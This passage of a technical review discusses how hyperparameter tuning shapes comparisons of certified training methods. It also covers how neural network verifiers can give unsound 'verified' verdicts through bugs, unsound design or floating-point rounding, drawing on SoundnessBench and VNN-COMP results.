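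On Tiny ImageNet, SABR and MTL-IBP share the combined front of all methods, with SABR stronger where natural accuracy is high and MTL-IBP stronger where certified accuracy is high. The pattern is similar but weaker on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP make up the part of the front with high natural accuracy, where one IBP network reaches 62.2% natural and 28.3% certified accuracy.

On MNIST at 0.3, the fronts of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP nearly coincide. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this dataset and advise caution about small reported gains.

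Between the networks with the highest certified accuracy on each front, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.4 points at 8/255 and 8.9 points on Tiny ImageNet. The large leads therefore remain after better tuning of both methods, while the small one is within the half-point margin that Kaulen and colleagues require. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP leads in the networks they selected, with 94.00% against 93.73% for MTL-IBP, but that difference is also within the margin.

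### What equal tuning can mean

SABR's result on Tiny ImageNet is the most striking in the table because the benchmark had also tuned SABR systematically. MTL-IBP led SABR by 6.8 points of certified accuracy in the benchmark. The lead is 1.8 points when comparing the network with the highest certified accuracy on each method's front, and the SABR network has slightly higher natural accuracy.

The search spaces offer a plausible explanation. For λ, the relative size of SABR's small box, Mao and colleagues started from published values and only increased them, using 0.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues allowed any value from 0.001 to 0.5, and their search selected values of 0.001 to 0.002, which the benchmark's procedure could not have reached with any number of runs. Their search also selected a larger training radius, so λ may not be the full explanation.

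The newer search space also has gaps. Kaulen and colleagues intended it to include every value that earlier papers had used, but its upper limit for λ is 0.5, and the benchmark had found 0.7 to be best for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In that setting, their SABR network with the highest certified accuracy uses the upper limit of 0.5 and reaches 34.96%, compared with 35.34% in the benchmark. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's weight on the IBP loss ended up at about 0.001, the lowest value allowed, so a lower one might have been better.

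Giving two methods the same range of values does not make their tuning equal, because their settings mean different things. The methods also differ in how many settings they have. In the newer study, all methods share ten adjustable settings. IBP adds two, CROWN-IBP adds three, and SABR and MTL-IBP add four each. A search with 100 trials therefore explores IBP's 12 settings more thoroughly than the 14 of SABR or MTL-IBP.

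The definition of a method can also depend on the search space. IBP and CROWN-IBP originally mixed the certified loss with the ordinary loss, but later work dropped the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues allowed it back with a weight of at most 0.3. Kaulen and colleagues allowed any weight, and for the table's CROWN-IBP network at 2/255, the tuned weight was above 0.6. They consider this mixture crucial to the method's much better results. Whether a network trained mostly on the ordinary loss still counts as the same baseline is partly a matter of convention.

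Tuning can also be unequal when every method gets the same number of trials, because trials take longer for some methods than for others. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same number, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the search took 96 hours for IBP, 227 for SABR, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. With equal computing time, IBP could have had more than three times as many trials as CROWN-IBP.

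More tuning trials might not have helped IBP or MTL-IBP much. The last 25 of each method's 100 trials increased the hypervolume by 0.6% for IBP and not at all for MTL-IBP, but by 2.9% for CROWN-IBP, which evidently had not finished improving. A fairer rule might be to tune each method until it stops improving, although this would favour methods that take a lot of compute to tune.

Both studies chose their settings by performance on the test set, which Kaulen and colleagues call "clearly problematic" but common in this field. The best result among 300 networks tested on the same images is likely to be partly due to luck, and trying more combinations of settings increases the effect of luck.

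To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At 2/255, the fronts from the original searches dominated the new ones for every method, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. However, if the networks in the new searches had fewer images to train on, that may explain some of the loss.

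The compute that such studies require limits who can repeat them. On Tiny ImageNet, the search took about 1,500 hours on high-end GPUs for each of SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. Verification time is easier to reduce. Lowering the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. The CIFAR-10 fronts kept nearly the same shape under the lower limit, whereas halving the number of trials degraded the results more.

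Tracing a front takes less computation if good settings are already known. Kaulen and colleagues took the published settings for MTL-IBP and varied only the weight on the IBP loss, using 20 values. At 8/255 this gave a front about as good as the full search, while at 2/255 the full search found somewhat better networks. The shortcut depends on the other published settings being well tuned, and it can't be used for plain IBP, which in its usual form has no such weight.

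## Whether a "verified" verdict can be trusted

All the comparisons so far have assumed that the verifiers are sound. Certified accuracy counts "verified" verdicts, and a wrong one raises the score as much as a right one. In the earlier example, a network classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, and 40 of those survive an attack. A program could run the attack and return "verified" for every survivor. It would score 40%, the highest score consistent with the attack, even if only 30 of the images were robust. A sound verifier that certified 25 of them would rank below it.

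VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as verified. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No participant had found a counterexample to any of the properties, so the competition results did not reveal the error.

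### Mathematics, code and arithmetic

A verifier can be unsound because its mathematics does not justify the verdict, because its code departs from the mathematics, or because computers round numbers.

SobolBox, a competition entry, is mathematically unsound by design. It evaluates the network at sampled inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and returns "verified" if the range of outputs it has found satisfies the property. That range may be narrower than the true range, but never wider, and the tool's own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". An unsound method can still be right most of the time, which makes its errors harder to notice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SobolBox tied for first place on two of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. The organisers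 accepted 204 of its "verified" verdicts and recorded two wrong answers.

Coding errors are also hard to notice, because a bound that is too tight to be valid looks like a good result. Rounding affects the computed bounds even when the code is correct.

### The order of addition

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. A sum of three numbers can then depend on the order of addition:

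$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1$$

The exact answer is 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may use either order, and the order can change with the hardware or software library.

With ordinary weights, the differences are usually tiny and matter only when a margin is close to zero, but someone can deliberately choose weights that make the differences decisive. A neuron that computes the sum above outputs 1 or 0 depending on the order of addition, and later layers can use that output to switch between a robust network and a fragile one. Researchers have built such networks, and complete verifiers classified them as robust even though they had adversarial examples when run.

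The standard defence is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the interval contains the exact result. With the first order of addition, the interval is 100,000,000 to 100,000,008 after one step and 0 to 8 at the end. With the second order, no step needs rounding and the final interval is 1 to 1. Both final intervals contain the exact answer, 1, but the second excludes the 0 that a deployed network would compute if it added in the first order.

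*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that a valid bound on a network's exact output need not bound the output that the deployed network computes. The paper also presents networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

A verifier can cover every order of addition by widening its intervals to allow for rounding, because the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)uS in any order. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic and S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. In the example, the allowance is about 24, so the interval runs from −23 to 25 and contains both 0 and 1. For a neuron that adds 3,072 terms with S = 100, the allowance is about 0.02, although actual errors are usually much smaller. A verifier that accounts for rounding can score lower than one that ignores it, because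 wider intervals lead to fewer certificates.

Rounding also undermines randomised smoothing. Its certificate relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images being hard to tell apart, but rounding can leave a trace of the original image. For example, if a pixel with value 0.5 receives noise of about −0.499, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic makes both the noise and the result, about 0.001, multiples of 2⁻²⁵. If the pixel's value is 0, a result near 0.001 is just the noise, which can have much finer digits. A base classifier can sometimes use the last digits to distinguish the two cases and vote accordingly. Researchers have used such traces to construct classifiers that receive false certificates. One remedy is to represent pixels and noise as whole numbers on the same scale, so that adding them needs no rounding.

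### A benchmark with planted counterexamples

On most hard test cases nobody knows the right answer, so Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a set of 26 small networks with planted adversarial examples. The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1. Each input belongs to one of two classes, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.2 or 0.5. Each network comes with ten inputs that have a planted adversarial example and ten that do not, so that developers cannot assume every "verified" is wrong.

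Most verifiers run an attack before attempting a proof, so the planted points had to be hard to find. One part of the training loss pushes the network to misclassify each planted point until the wrong class leads by 0.01. The other part is adversarial training on all 20 inputs, using the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data so that the network stays resistant to earlier ones. Training with only the latest attack left no planted point hidden from attacks in the networks tested.

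Each input was then attacked with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. A planted counterexample was kept only if both attacks failed, which left 206 of 260. These counterexamples lie in very small pockets. In one network with radius 0.5, moving a planted point by an average of 0.00026 restored the correct class.

Three of the four verifiers tested returned "verified" for some of these inputs within the 100-second limit. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages. Splitting inputs means branch and bound divides the input region instead of fixing neurons on or off.

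| Verifier | Networks with false verdicts | Hidden counterexamples in them | False "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 18 | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformers | 20 | 19 |

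Neither PyRAT, the fourth verifier, nor the 2024 version of Marabou made such an error, but they don't support the vision transformers either. No verifier made the error on the plain ReLU networks without pooling, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. Most comparisons in the earlier sections used such networks.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute CROWN-style bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library produced invalid bounds without a warning. The developers have since fixed this. Several α,β-CROWN developers also worked on SoundnessBench, so the benchmark exposed a fault in their own tool. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect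 the connection to a commercial solver.

On the pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "verified" 70 to 75% of the inputs without planted counterexamples, while PyRAT and both versions of Marabou verified none. In an ordinary comparison, the bug in the first two tools would have given them an apparent lead of at least 70 percentage points.

Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence about a verifier's soundness than failing it. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the limits on hidden neurons by a fixed fraction. On four networks, the first false "verified" appeared only when that fraction reached 26 to 50%, depending on the network. A verifier whose limits were 20% too narrow would have passed, probably because its bounds would still have been too loose for it to return "verified" on such difficult networks. PyRAT's lack of false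 "verified" verdicts on the pooling networks is also weak evidence, because it verified nothing there.

### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP requires any tool that claims a counterexample to submit the input. The organisers then run the network on it, so they can detect a false "not robust" verdict with one evaluation. They detect a false "verified" verdict only if another tool submits a valid counterexample to the same property, and otherwise the verdict earns the full 10 points.

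Rounding complicates even this check. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The table shows the wrong answers in the main track, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

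| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

For each tool, the number of accepted "verified" verdicts falls by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rises, and accepted counterexamples stay the same in number. All 433 additional errors are therefore "verified" verdicts that a near-miss counterexample contradicted. Some of these verdicts may be correct because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, a tolerance changes the problem, and a property can hold exactly but fail once it is relaxed slightly.

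Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with fixed software. If the recomputed output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that answered "verified".

Under these rules, the organisers recorded 1,135 wrong answers in the main track, but 955 came from Agate, an early prototype. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, so many of these errors were probably false claims of "not robust". The other 12 tools gave 180 wrong answers out of about 24,300, or 0.7%. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, nearly all on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN had one, on a new version of SoundnessBench. These totals combine false "verified" verdicts with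 invalid or missing counterexamples, so they do not measure unsoundness alone. The 2025 and 2026 totals are not directly comparable because the tools, benchmarks and rules changed.

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, had no recorded errors in 3,108 solved cases. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The clean record is encouraging for code produced that way, but the competition detects a wrong "verified" verdict only when another tool finds a counterexample.

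In 2026, a tool called ACT returned "verified" on all 200 cases in the vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. But on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT verified 35 cases and α,β-CROWN verified 127. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verdicts. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the top score. Its verdicts may all be correct, but the competition had no way to confirm them.

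### What a comparison can check

The easiest check is to attack every input that a verifier has certified. Researchers have to compare the results image by image, because an attack and a verifier can both report 34% robust accuracy even when the attack broke some of the certified images. The attack should also be stronger than the one built into the verifier, which has already failed on these inputs. Search methods differ widely in how many counterexamples they find. On the 60 cases of the 2026 SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7.

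Running several verifiers helps if they do not share the code that computes the bounds. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT could not have revealed the pooling bug, because both used the faulty library. A "verified" verdict from one tool does not contradict a timeout from another, but such cases still deserve a closer look, especially when only one tool can verify them.

The ACT tool includes another test, which checks a verifier's intermediate results. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that every neuron's value lies within the limits the verifier computed. Any value outside its limits reveals an error in the verifier, even if the network classifies the input correctly. The test can therefore catch a bug like the one in average pooling without an adversarial example.

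A checkable proof gives stronger assurance. For the two-input network at ε = 1, the proof could list the three final cases from branch and bound (h₁ off, h₁ on with h₂ off, and both on) and give the linear formula that bounds h₁ + h₂ in each. A separate program would confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each formula follows from the network's equations and the ReLU inequalities, and that its largest value is 2, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't need the rules for choosing splits or slopes, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

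The proof grows with the number of branches, so storing and checking it can take a lot of space and time. Some verifiers already produce proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that this work is tied to particular verifiers and cannot test most others. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs for "verified" answers as a long-term goal. Even a correct proof in exact arithmetic applies only to the network as written down, so a guarantee for the deployed program must also allow for its rounding errors.
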